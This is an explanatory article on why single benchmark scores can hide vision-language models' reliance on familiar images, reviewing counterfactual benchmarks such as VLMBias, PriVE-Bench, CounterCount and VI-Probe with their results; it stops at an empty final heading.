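# Why benchmark accuracy can hide a vision-language model's reliance on visual familiarity

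## What a benchmark score measures and what it can hide

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and answers in text. For example, a user can give it a photograph of a street and ask how many bicycles are in it. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of images and questions with known answers, and usually report the result as a single percentage. A model can score high because the images show things that appeared very often in its training data, then fail at the same task when those things are altered or replaced with unfamiliar ones. Such a model relies on a shortcut, which is a way to get the right answers on the test items without using the skill the test's designers wanted to measure.

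### From an image to an answer

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on vision-language models, divides them into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins the two. The language model works on tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. The encoder has to produce lists of the same kind from pixels.

*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Gemma 3, a family of models from Google, turns an image into visual tokens. The encoder takes an image of 896 by 896 pixels, cuts it into a 64 by 64 grid of patches, each 14 by 14 pixels, and computes a list of numbers for each of the 4,096 patches. Averaging over neighboring patches shrinks the grid to 16 by 16, which leaves 256 visual tokens. Multiplying by a matrix of learned weights then brings each list to the length the language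 model uses. The 256 visual tokens go into the prompt with the tokens of the question.

Each visual token in this example corresponds only loosely to a square of 56 by 56 pixels, because the encoder has already mixed information between patches, as Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *Seeing without Looking*. Other models keep more tokens. In Qwen3-VL, a family of models from Alibaba, a small neural network merges each 2-by-2 block of encoder outputs into one token (Qwen Team, 2025, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*). *VTCBench* (2025) gives the token count as height times width divided by 16 × 16 × 4, or 784 for the same 896-by-896 image.

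The language model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image, the question and whatever it has written so far:

p(answer | image, question) = p(t₁ | image, question) × p(t₂ | t₁, image, question) × …

This calculation does not require the model to give the image any particular weight relative to the words. If the question "What color is the banana?" was nearly always followed by "yellow" in the training text, the model can give "yellow" a high probability with hardly any help from the visual tokens. It can also use the visual tokens to identify the banana but not its color, which may be enough to produce "yellow" if the bananas in the training images were yellow. On an ordinary photograph of a banana, both routes give the same answer as looking at the color.

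### From many answers to one figure

A benchmark item consists of an image, a question and a reference answer. A grader scores the model's answer to item i as sᵢ, usually 0 or 1, and the accuracy over N items is the average score, (s₁ + … + s_N) / N.

Benchmarks differ in how they grade answers. *VQA* (2015), which introduced an early and widely used dataset of questions about photographs, describes collecting ten human answers to each question. A model's answer earned the number of people who gave it divided by three, up to a maximum of 1, so matching three people earned full marks. Many recent benchmarks use a second language model as the grader. For *Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark of 544 questions that most people find easy, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) sampled six answers to each question and had Gemini 3.1 Pro mark each one right or wrong against the reference answer.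 A question's score was the share of its six answers marked right, and the headline score was the average over all questions. A model from a different company audited the answers marked wrong and flagged only 3% as possibly correct.

The marking can be quite reliable, but the average score doesn't show which items the model got wrong. It also gives every item equal weight, so the choice of images determines how much each kind of content counts.

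### Visual familiarity

Visual familiarity is how closely the contents of an image match things that appeared often in the model's training data. A yellow banana on a kitchen table is much more familiar than a blue one. Most developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders can rarely measure familiarity directly. Researchers instead use stand-ins, such as how often a thing's name appears on the web.

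*WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,500 questions that ask for the name of the thing in a picture, from famous logos to rare species. The researchers graded each question's difficulty by how many of five leading models answered it correctly, then compared difficulty with the name's rank in a vocabulary ordered by frequency. The easy questions clustered among the most common names, and harder questions tended to have rarer names. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model they tested in January 2026, had an overall accuracy of 47.4%. On a closely related measure, it scored 59.4 for sports and 45.1 for nature, which the researchers attribute to the amount of sports content on the web.

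Training practice can widen the imbalance between prominent and rare things. The Qwen Team writes that prominent things already appear more often in its data, with better descriptions, and that it samples them even more heavily to give the model a strong enough signal. It includes rare things in smaller proportions.

Combinations can be familiar too. In *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, Qu and Xie (2025) used pointwise mutual information to measure how much more often two words appear together in training captions than chance would predict. It is the logarithm of p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)), where p(a, b) is the probability that words a and b occur in the same caption. Dividing by the separate probabilities removes the effect of either word being common on its own. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model from 2023, on two standard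 benchmarks, VQAv2 and TextVQA. On both TextVQA and the open-ended VQAv2 questions, accuracy was about 15 points higher for the 5% of questions with the most familiar combinations by this measure than for the 5% with the least familiar.

That is a correlation, and questions about odd combinations may be harder for other reasons. Qu and Xie's second experiment is more direct, though it concerns only CLIP, an image encoder of the kind LLaVA uses. They pasted a small picture of another object onto photographs, covering at most a tenth of each, and had CLIP label the original photograph. Accuracy was 10 points lower when the pasted object rarely appeared with the main one than when it often did.

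Low WorldVQA scores on questions such as naming a rare bird are not evidence of a shortcut, because a person who did not know the bird would also fail. Familiarity becomes a problem for evaluation when the task should not depend on it, as in counting, comparing two shapes or reading off a color.

### Three things that look similar

Removing the image tests whether a model is guessing from the question text, because a model that is guessing would give the same answer without it. *CHIMERA* (Chi, Hou and colleagues, 2025) replaced diagrams with a blank image and tested 15 open models from 2024 and 2025 on four-option questions. Some did nearly as well as with the diagram, and the paper estimated the overall effect at about 15%, the largest of the shortcuts it measured. But a benchmark can pass this test and still reward familiarity. In *Beyond Entity Recognition* (2026), models that received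 only the question averaged 5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro with the image reached 57.1%. Those questions need the image, but the 5% figure doesn't show how much of it they need. For some questions, it may be just enough to identify a well-known thing.

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's own test items in a model's training data. A photograph of a dog taken after the model was trained cannot be contaminated, but dogs are still familiar to the model. Zhou and colleagues tried to remove contamination from WorldVQA by comparing every candidate image with two large public collections and replacing near-duplicates with new images captured from video. Models still did better on common things than on rare ones. Developers also train on private data that outsiders cannot search, so the check could not rule out all contamination, but it makes memory for particular test images a poor explanation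 of the whole pattern.

Weak perception of fine detail is the hardest of the three to separate from reliance on familiarity. Current models have this weakness. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), which tested models including GPT-6 Astra, accuracy on counting ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%, and all the models failed on the same 61.8% of the counting questions. A model that cannot resolve small things should do badly on both familiar and unfamiliar content, whereas a model that relies on familiarity does better on familiar content. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports such a difference in cases where perception does not seem to be the limiting factor. Models did much better on familiar things with names, even when their internal representations of the unfamiliar ones held the information the task required.

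In practice, poor perception and reliance on familiar answers probably work together. A model that cannot make out a detail still has to respond, and it is likely to fall back on the usual answer. A single wrong answer of "yellow" is therefore not enough to identify the cause.

### Changing the input

To find out whether accuracy depends on familiarity, an evaluator needs items that differ in familiarity and as little else as possible. A structurally equivalent input takes the same steps to answer as the original but shows or means something different. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) tested six models on the same geometric transformations of natural photographs, sketches, symbolic characters and unfamiliar scripts. Judging whether an image has been rotated takes the same steps for all four kinds of image, but performance held up on the photographs and fell sharply on the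 rest. The familiarity gap is accuracy on familiar inputs minus accuracy on structurally equivalent inputs that are altered or unfamiliar.

Changing an image may or may not change the correct answer to a question about it. Suppose an editor turns three bananas in a photograph blue. The edit is answer-preserving for the question "How many bananas are there?" because the correct answer is still three. It is answer-reversing for "What color are the bananas?" because the correct answer is now blue. The label therefore applies to the image and question together.

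The two kinds of change give different evidence. After an answer-reversing change, a model that relies on familiarity predictably gives the answer that is right for the usual version of the thing shown, such as yellow for a banana or four legs for a dog. An evaluator can count how many of the errors are of that kind. Lan and colleagues made this type of change when they replaced the object a question asked about with an unrelated one, so that the correct answer to "Is there a …?" went from yes to no.

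When an edit makes an image unfamiliar but leaves the correct answer unchanged, accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model relied on familiarity. If accuracy drops, the edit may have removed something the model relied on, or it may have made the image harder to read. If accuracy doesn't drop, the model may have counted properly, or the correct answer, three, may already have been the most likely guess.

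A careful experiment adds a matched control, a comparison item with the same visual change but without the familiar content. For a picture of three blue bananas, the control could be three plain curved shapes in the same blue. If a model calls the shapes blue but the bananas yellow, it can evidently perceive that blue, and its error is due to the bananas. It is also useful to report pair accuracy, the share of original-and-altered pairs in which the model gets both items right. A model that always gives the familiar answer scores zero on pairs where the alteration changes the correct answer.

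### Two models with the same score

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, of which 900 show familiar things and 100 show unfamiliar ones. Model A answers 95% of the familiar items and 40% of the unfamiliar ones correctly. For Model B, the figures are 90% and 85%. Model A gets 855 + 40 = 895 items right and Model B gets 810 + 85 = 895, so both score 89.5%.

Model A has a familiarity gap of 55 points, and Model B has a gap of 5 points. If u is the share of unfamiliar items, overall accuracy equals accuracy on familiar items minus u times the gap, which is 95 − 55u for Model A and 90 − 5u for Model B.

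| Share of unfamiliar items | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92.25% | 89.75% |
| 10% | 89.5% | 89.5% |
| 50% | 67.5% | 87.5% |
| 100% | 40% | 85% |

When half the items are unfamiliar, Model A's score falls by 22 points and Model B's by 2, although neither model has changed. The first row seems to me at least as troubling in practice, because Model A scores higher when only 5% of the items are unfamiliar. A benchmark of ordinary photographs can therefore rank the more brittle model first.

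If a tenth of the items are unfamiliar, an overall score of 89.5% is compatible with any accuracy on those items. A model could reach that score by getting every unfamiliar item wrong and 99.4% of the familiar ones right, or by getting every unfamiliar item right and 88.3% of the familiar ones. Separate scores for the two groups would show the difference, but the items have to be labeled first, and the smaller group has to be large enough. With 100 unfamiliar items, the standard error on Model A's 40% is about 5 points. With 10, it would be about 15. Averaging an original item with its reversed version loses information in a similar way, as the work on optical illusions shows.

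The strongest models of late 2026 also have weaknesses that an average score hides. The five best in Kelly and colleagues' test scored 96% to 98% on single tries. The test groups its questions in fours, with an original and three variants that keep the task's logic but not always its answer. When a model had to answer all four correctly on four tries each, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. If errors were random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all sixteen answers right only about 61% of the time. The actual figure is much higher, which means that the errors are concentrated in particular questions. Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers concerned visual perception.

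This result shows that a model can score 97% and still fail repeatedly on certain simple images. It does not measure the familiarity gap, because the images were not sorted by familiarity. The variants were also harder than a random selection would be, since each was kept only if at least one model in a test panel had failed on it.

### History: answer statistics in visual question answering, 2015–2017

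The first shortcuts to cause concern in this field were in the text of the questions. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found that in the VQA dataset "tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". The question writers could see the image and tended to ask about things in it. As a result, answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" gave 87% accuracy on those questions.

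The scoring rule inflated scores further. An answer earned full marks if at least three out of ten people had given it, so when people disagreed, "yes" and "no" could both earn full marks. "Yes" was the majority answer to 58% of the yes/no questions, but *Visual Question Answering* (2016) puts the score for always answering "yes" at 71%.

Goyal and colleagues responded by building VQA v2. For each question, they showed a worker 24 images similar to the original and asked for one on which the question still made sense but had a different answer. When they trained MCB, the model that won the 2016 VQA competition, on the old data, it scored 60.36% on the old test data and 54.22% on the new. A model that never received the image was only 12 points behind MCB on the old data, at 48.21%, and fell to 41.40% on the new.

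Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, built VQA-CP by redividing existing images and questions between training and testing so that the usual answers to each type of question differed between the two. For example, "white" might be a common color in training and "black" the most common in the test. After retraining, MCB scored 36.33% on the new division of VQA v2, against 59.71% on the original, and SAN, another well-known model of the time, fell from 52.02% to 24.96%. These falls show that the models depended heavily on the training statistics. On the new division, those statistics favor wrong answers, so using them at all lowers a model's score. SAN's 27-point fall therefore does not mean that 27 points of its earlier score were guesswork.

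Neither remedy dealt fully with familiar images. Goyal and colleagues' workers could find no suitable second image for 22% of the questions. Sometimes the object was too small for similar images to include it. In other cases, hardly any photographs show what the workers needed, and Goyal and colleagues give the example of a banana that is not yellow. For such questions, the familiar answer stayed correct, so a model could still be marked correct by identifying the banana and ignoring its color. Detecting this requires someone to create the missing image.

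## Familiar animals, logos and flags with one element changed

Image generators can now produce the pictures that Goyal and colleagues' workers could not find. *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) introduces VLMBias, a benchmark built with image generators and ordinary drawing code. Most of its 1,392 images show a well-known thing with one element added, removed or replaced, such as a dog with five legs or an Adidas logo with four stripes. The main questions about these images ask the model to count that element, so the edits are answer-reversing.

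### Making the images and questions

The researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini list 100 well-known animal species. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash drew each one from the side and then added a leg, with four attempts per animal. The researchers inspected the results and kept one good image for each of 91 animals (68 mammals with five legs and 23 birds with three). OpenAI's GPT-4o drew altered logos for three car brands and two shoe brands, and the final images show them on cars and on athletes' shoes.

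The researchers used code to make the other images. They added or removed a star or stripe on 20 national flags, removed or replaced one piece in the starting positions of chess and xiangqi (Chinese chess), and added or removed a row or column on four kinds of game board. The sixth subject is optical illusions. The seventh is a set of grids that the researchers invented, in which the number of marks per cell rises toward the center and one cell breaks the pattern. In these grids, the "familiar" answer is the one that fits the pattern of the surrounding cells, so it comes from the image and not from training.

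Each image except the illusions has two counting questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" and "Count the legs of this animal." Neither names the animal or mentions a usual number, and they call the Nike swoosh a "stylized curve". Several earlier benchmarks put the misleading idea in the question, so either the picture or the text could have caused the error. A third question, answered yes or no, asks for example whether this is an animal with four legs.

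The researchers also tested every image at three sizes, with a longer side of 384, 768 or 1,152 pixels. Accuracy rose only from 15.43% to 18.28% as size increased, a smaller gain than expected if the models were missing details because the images were small.

### Results on the originals and the altered images

Vo and colleagues tested five models from the first half of 2025. Three of them (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini) wrote out reasoning before they answered, and the other two (GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7) answered directly. The researchers first showed the models 66 unmodified images and asked them to identify each subject and answer the matching question about it. All five scored 100%. On the altered images, their mean accuracy was 17.05%, ranging from 13.88% for GPT-4.1 to 20.25% for o4-mini.

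The check on the originals is the key step in the design because it shows that the models recognized the subjects and interpreted the questions correctly. Unfamiliarity with pumas or the Audi logo therefore cannot explain the later errors. But passing the check does not require counting, because a model that recognizes a puma can answer "four" from memory.

The table gives the five models' mean for each subject. The bias rate is the share of all answers that match the familiar answer.

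| Subject | Images | Accuracy | Bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 273 | 2.12% | 94.14% |
| Logos | 207 | 6.13% | 92.99% |
| Flags | 120 | 9.25% | 88.92% |
| Chess and xiangqi pieces | 144 | 26.25% | 67.92% |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 84 | 2.26% | 93.45% |
| Optical illusions | 396 | 50.87% | 49.05% |
| Patterned grids | 168 | 22.44% | 43.45% |
| Mean of the seven subjects | | 17.05% | 75.70% |

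The illusion questions raise the mean accuracy because they have yes-or-no answers, so guessing is right about 50% of the time. The mean accuracy across the other six subjects is 11.4%.

The models averaged 2.50% accuracy on the five-legged mammals and 1.01% on the three-legged birds. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave the usual number of legs for every altered animal. Only GPT-4.1 got any of the birds right (5.07%). The models did better with the stars on flags (11.79%) than with the stripes (4.52%), perhaps because stripes touch one another. Reasoning made a clear difference only on the chess pieces, where the three reasoning models scored between 26.74% and 44.10% and the other two scored about 9%.

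Models were more accurate on shoe logos (17.57%) than on car logos (0.44%), where the emblem is much smaller. In early trials, some models, including o4-mini, correctly counted the four stripes of an altered Adidas logo on a white background, so the researchers made the task harder by moving the logos to the settings where people usually see them. The 17.05% score therefore comes from images that the researchers chose partly because models failed on them, and it does not estimate how often a model would fail on altered objects in general.

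### What the bias rate adds

Accuracy alone cannot show whether a model is answering from memory or counting badly, because either would make it get the altered dog wrong. A model that counts badly should give a spread of wrong numbers rather than repeat the familiar one, as a model relying on memory should. In VLMBias, 75.70% of all answers were the familiar answer, and about 7% were wrong in some other way.

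This does not necessarily show reliance on memory. Every altered animal has exactly one extra leg, so a model that tries to count but overlooks a leg also arrives at the familiar number. The flags help distinguish the two explanations because half of them have an element missing. For those flags, the familiar answer is one more than the number shown, which a model cannot reach by overlooking a star. Since 88.92% of all answers about flags were familiar, at least 77.8% of answers about the flags with a missing element must have been familiar, even if every answer about the other half was too.

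### Background, names and longer reasoning

If recognizing the subject triggers the familiar answer, making it harder to recognize should raise accuracy. Vo and colleagues cut the objects out of their photographic backgrounds and redrew the code-generated images without backgrounds. Mean accuracy rose by 21.09 points to 38.14%, and the bias rate fell from 75.70% to 35.12%. The bias rate fell by nearly twice as much as accuracy rose because other wrong answers increased from about 7% to about 27%. When the models stopped giving the familiar answer, they gave a different wrong answer about half the time, so their reliance on memory had been hiding some weakness at counting. Removing the background also removes clutter, which may account for part of the gain in accuracy.

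Printing the subject's name, such as "Adidas", above the picture lowered mean accuracy by 4.49 points to 12.56%. The two OpenAI reasoning models fell the most, by more than 6 points each. Telling the models to ignore prior knowledge and answer only from the image raised accuracy by only 1.87 points.

On a subset of the questions, accuracy rose to about 40% as the number of reasoning tokens increased, then declined. This is a correlation, since each model determines how long it reasons and may reason longest on the questions that are hardest for it. The bias rate kept falling even as accuracy declined, so very long reasoning mostly replaced the familiar answer with a different wrong one. In 36.1% of cases, o3 used no reasoning tokens.

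The pattern is similar when a model has tools to zoom in or crop the image. In ChatGPT, o4-mini used these tools on only 29.66% of the questions. It scored 51.59% on those questions and 25.08% overall. Even with tools, it got just 8.33% of the altered animals right.

### The objection that counting is hard anyway

Vision-language models do count poorly. *HumanSightBench* found this in still images, and *CountVideoBench* (2026) found it in video, where no model gave the exact number more than 27.6% of the time. On a subset of those videos, twenty people averaged 90.8%, while the best models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 26.9%. One of Vo and colleagues' own tests is also consistent with weak perception. They put the normal and the altered animal side by side and asked whether the two had the same number of legs. The correct answer was always "no", but the models gave it only 11.76% of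 the time.

Several findings suggest that familiarity is not the only cause of these errors. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the image encoder in LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model. The classifier distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals with 95.26% accuracy. The full model scored 49.71% on the same task, no better than chance, and answered "4" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals. With plain rectangles in place of legs, a rough matched control, its accuracy rose to 65.52%, which is still poor, so this model has trouble counting even when it has no memorized answer to rely on. The classifier may have picked up traces of the editing as well as the legs.

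Models trained to point at objects did much better on the animals. Moondream-2B, which is far smaller than the commercial models, lists the coordinates of each object it finds, and the length of the list is the count. It scored 74.36% on the altered animals. Molmo-72B, an open model from 2024, scored 90.11% when it pointed. Evidently, a model can detect the extra leg when it locates legs one at a time. But Moondream-2B scored 1.79% on the game boards and 0% on the patterned grids, so pointing does not work for every kind of image.

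Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the objection in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* by adding worked examples to the prompt. Each example showed another animal, normal or altered, and gave its correct number of legs. Such examples do not change the model's parameters, so they should be of little help to a model that cannot count legs at all. With 16 examples, accuracy on altered animals rose by 29.4 points for the largest Qwen3-VL model, from 2025, and by 32.6 points for a smaller one. Accuracy on normal animals fell by 6 to 7 points, so some of the gain may come from the models becoming more likely to give unusual numbers. The net improvement was still 18 to 21 points.

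Examples help some models much more than others. When Vo and colleagues gave o4-mini one normal and one altered animal as examples, its accuracy rose from 0.18% to 1.84%, and some of its responses included doubts about whether the labels were right. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.52% to 25.27%.

Perhaps the neatest evidence comes from *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026), which sorted results by the number of parts to count. On altered images, accuracy fell from 69% when the right answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more, as expected if larger numbers are harder to count. Accuracy on normal images did not decline in this way. If models were counting on normal images too, they should be less accurate on a spider's eight legs than on a dog's two ears.

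These results suggest that the models make errors for two reasons. They count worse than people do, and on familiar objects they often don't count at all.

### The objection that generated images mislead the models

Gemini drew the altered animals and GPT-4o the altered logos, but both generators can also default to familiar versions. Gemini 2.0 Flash often drew the usual four circles when asked for an Audi with five in its emblem. If the researchers missed such an image, a model that counted the circles correctly would be marked wrong.

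Vo and colleagues checked whether models did unusually well or badly on images generated by a model from their own family and found no clear pattern. On the logos generated by GPT-4o, the bias rate was 88.73% for GPT-4.1, 98.04% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 96.79% for Claude Sonnet 3.7. This check would not detect a flaw in the images that misleads all models alike. Accuracy was also below 10% on the flags and game boards, which are better evidence because they were drawn by code and the number of elements in each is known exactly.

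The researchers also showed the animals to 78 people. Those who saw each picture for two seconds got 93.75% of the altered ones right, so the extra legs are not ambiguous. At a fifth of a second, accuracy fell to 50%, and about a third of the answers were the animal's usual number of legs. People also rely on familiarity when they get only a glimpse, though each viewing time had just 16 to 28 participants.

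### PriVE-Bench

Apart from its illusions, VLMBias mainly tests counting. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, July 2026) introduced PriVE-Bench, which extends the method to other kinds of question. Its five domains are missing object parts, counting, altered logos and fashion patterns, altered everyday objects, and brain scans. In the scans, the researchers replaced the tumor region with the same region from a different type of MRI image, and the model has to detect the mismatch.

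Every answer gets one of three labels: correct, familiar-answer error or other error. The three shares add up to 100%, apart from rounding. The familiar-answer share is the same measure as the bias rate in VLMBias. Sun and colleagues tested eight models from 2025: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and six open models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 families. These are the averages over all eight.

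| Domain | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on altered images | Familiar-answer errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing parts | 84.2% | 52.8% | 43.3% | 3.9% |
| Counting | 83.1% | 17.0% | 77.9% | 5.1% |
| Fashion | 66.1% | 29.5% | 68.4% | 2.1% |
| Everyday objects | 85.7% | 53.9% | 45.5% | 0.6% |
| Brain scans | 53.4% | 34.6% | 59.2% | 6.2% |

Accuracy drops by far the most on counting. The results on altered counting images are very close to the overall VLMBias averages, although the pictures and most of the models are different. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 93.2% on the normal counting images to 15.1% on the altered ones, where 84.5% of its responses were the familiar answer. The brain scan results are harder to interpret because the models did badly even on the unaltered scans.

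PriVE-Bench's prompts state the usual expectation before asking the question, which raises the familiar-answer figures and makes the benchmark a stress test rather than a measure of everyday use. Some questions are yes-or-no, which also raises the figures because a wrong answer is almost certain to be the familiar one. The small share of other errors is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if all the questions were open-ended. Sun and colleagues also switched off extended reasoning wherever they could.

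They then gave the models cropped or enlarged views of the altered part. The better of the two views raised GPT-5's average accuracy by 4.5 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 11.8, but the open models gained little or did worse. On counting, the enlarged view lowered average accuracy by 3.1 points. Removing the background had helped in VLMBias. A likely reason for the difference is that the models saw the enlarged view alongside the full picture, where the familiar object was as recognizable as before.

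### Results on newer models

Vo and colleagues later ran VLMBias on two models from the second half of 2025. Grok 4 scored 17.71%, slightly below o4-mini. GPT-5 scored 30.72%, but more than half of its gain over o4-mini came from the chess pieces, where it reached 84.72%. It scored 4.76% on the altered animals.

CounterCount is the closest thing to a rerun for models from 2026, but it uses new images. Alzahrani and colleagues made 554 pairs of normal and altered pictures, using a Google image generator for both. Any general oddity of generated images should therefore affect both pictures in a pair. Many of the edits change the count by more than one, for example by giving a giraffe five heads. Each question offers four numbers, including the true count and the familiar one.

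Sixteen models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones. When they got an altered image wrong, they chose the familiar count 77% of the time, compared with about 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. They made this error much more often when a part was missing (64% to 67% of answers) than when there were extra parts (22% to 36%). People scored 98.9% on the normal images and 97.5% on the altered ones, but those figures come from a majority vote of 25 people per image, which hides individual mistakes.

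Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, had the highest accuracy on the normal images (96.9%) but fell to 47.5% on the altered ones. Two open models from 2026, Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%), did best on the altered images. GPT-5.6 Luna, from July 2026, did worse than both.

The failure had clearly not disappeared by mid-2026. It may have shrunk, but the rise from 17.05% in VLMBias to 49.5% in CounterCount does not prove it, because the two tests differed in their images, the size of the edits and the form of the questions. These results are also weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026. GPT-5.6 Luna was probably not OpenAI's best model even in July, since Kelly and colleagues class its successor, GPT-6 Luna, among the smallest and fastest models. Alzahrani and colleagues also ran their main test with reasoning switched off. Switching it on for four open models from 2026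 raised accuracy on the altered images by an average of only 3.8 points, but they did not test this on Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6 Luna.

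## Optical illusions with the correct answer reversed

On the optical illusions in VLMBias, the five models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. But half of the images were standard illusions and half were altered, so a model that gave the same answer to all of them would also score about 50%. In January 2026, *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues) introduced VI-Probe to tell these two cases apart.

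### Seeing or remembering the Ebbinghaus figure

The Ebbinghaus figure contains two circles of equal size. Large circles surround one of them and small circles surround the other, which makes the first look smaller to most people. Vision-language models often answer, correctly, that the two are the same size. A model could reach that answer by comparing the circles, or by recognizing a famous figure and repeating the usual explanation.

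An evaluator can redraw the Ebbinghaus illusion so that one central circle really is larger, which tests whether a model compares the circles or recalls the familiar answer. The correct answer is now "different", but a model that relies on memory should still answer "the same".

A model could also answer "the same" because it cannot see the difference in size, so the matched control shows the two unequal circles with nothing around them.

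Benchmarks without reversed versions cannot distinguish seeing an illusion from recalling its usual answer. *Seeing Is Believing?* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested people and models with 1,004 questions about illusions and odd images. People averaged 93.30%, while the best model, Gemini 3 Pro from 2025, scored 69.23%. GPT-4 Turbo scored 87.95% on the motion illusions without receiving any image, so a correct answer to those questions is little evidence that a model saw the illusion.

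### The images and the paired questions

Of the 27 illusions in VI-Probe, 11 concern size or length, 7 brightness or color, and 9 whether lines are straight, parallel or aligned. Sun and colleagues varied irrelevant features, such as the colors in a size illusion, to make 870 original images. For each original, they made ten altered versions in which the property in question really differs, by graded amounts. In the public dataset, *VI Probe*, the altered line-length images have strengths from 0.5 to 0.9 and from 1.1 to 1.5, skipping 1.0 presumably because the lines would then be equal. Every original and altered image also has a control without the elements that cause the illusion.

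The researchers asked two opposite questions about each image, such as "Are the two lines the same length?" and "Are the two lines different in length?" Polarity-flip consistency is the share of images for which the model gives opposite answers to the two, as it should. Opposite answers can still both be wrong. In VI-Probe's main results, an image therefore counts as correct only if both answers are right. (This is not pair accuracy, because both questions concern the same image.)

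Some simple ways of answering would produce these scores:

| Way of answering | Consistency | Originals | Altered | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "the same" | 100% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always "different" | 100% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| "Yes" to every question | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A coin flip for each question | 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The paired questions remove any benefit from a habit of saying yes, which matters because "yes" is the correct answer to the first question for the original versions of 25 of the 27 illusions. GPT-5 was consistent, giving opposite answers to the two questions, 92.32% of the time, but both answers were wrong in 31.08% of cases. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, gave the same answer to both questions 46.82% of the time, so its scores partly reflect trouble with the wording.

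### An average that conceals opposite results

Sun and colleagues tested 15 models from 2025. GPT-5 scored 91.72% on the original illusions and 4.45% on the altered ones. The average, 48.09%, looks like guessing on yes-or-no questions, but random guessing would score about 50% on each half of the test. GPT-5's pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which it answered both versions correctly, cannot be higher than 4.45%.

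Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-VL-8B also averaged 48.09%, with very different scores on the two halves. The table shows 12 of the 15 models. The last column is the illusion multiplier, which the next part explains.

| Model | Illusion, original | Illusion, altered | Average | Control, original | Control, altered | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.72% | 4.45% | 48.09% | 96.55% | 52.24% | 1.97 |
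| GPT-5 Mini | 87.24% | 8.97% | 48.10% | 93.45% | 30.38% | 1.24 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 46.21% | 47.41% | 46.81% | 55.86% | 66.14% | 0.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.93% | 27.55% | 47.74% | 88.97% | 49.17% | 1.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.69% | 26.17% | 48.43% | 88.97% | 45.10% | 1.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.52% | 50.66% | 48.09% | 83.79% | 61.55% | 0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.52% | 20.90% | 48.21% | 92.07% | 50.17% | 1.30 |
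| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 52.07% | 42.00% | 47.03% | 82.07% | 46.72% | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 70.69% | 23.14% | 46.91% | 88.97% | 30.34% | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.93% | 15.55% | 46.74% | 89.31% | 24.17% | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63.45% | 32.72% | 48.09% | 93.79% | 28.79% | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.41% | 14.07% | 18.24% | 74.48% | 10.72% | 0.13 |

The average hides so much partly because it weights the original and altered images equally, although there are ten times as many altered ones. If every image counted equally, GPT-5 would score about 12% and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 50%.

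A model whose answers do not depend on whether an image has been altered cannot average more than 50%. If it consistently answers "the same" for a share s of the images and "different" for a share d, it scores s on the originals and d on the altered images. Its average is (s + d)/2, and s + d cannot exceed 1. None of the 15 models averaged more than 50%, so the averages provide no evidence that any of them detected the alterations overall.

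### The illusion multiplier

The illusion multiplier compares the change in accuracy on the illusions with the change on the controls:

R = |illusion original − illusion altered| / |control original − control altered|

GPT-5's accuracy fell from 91.72% to 4.45% on the illusions, a drop of 87.27 points, and from 96.55% to 52.24% on the controls, a drop of 44.31 points. The multiplier is the first drop divided by the second, 87.27 / 44.31 = 1.97, so accuracy fell about twice as much when the familiar pattern was present. Sun and colleagues add 0.001 to the denominator, with accuracy written as a fraction, to avoid dividing by zero.

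Sun and colleagues interpret a value above 1, as for GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, as memory overriding what the model sees. They interpret a value near 1, as for Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, as competition between memory and perception. A value below 1, as for all seven Qwen models, indicates weak visual processing. From this they argue that models repeat the familiar answer for different reasons and that the more capable ones rely more on memory.

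### What the fall on the controls means

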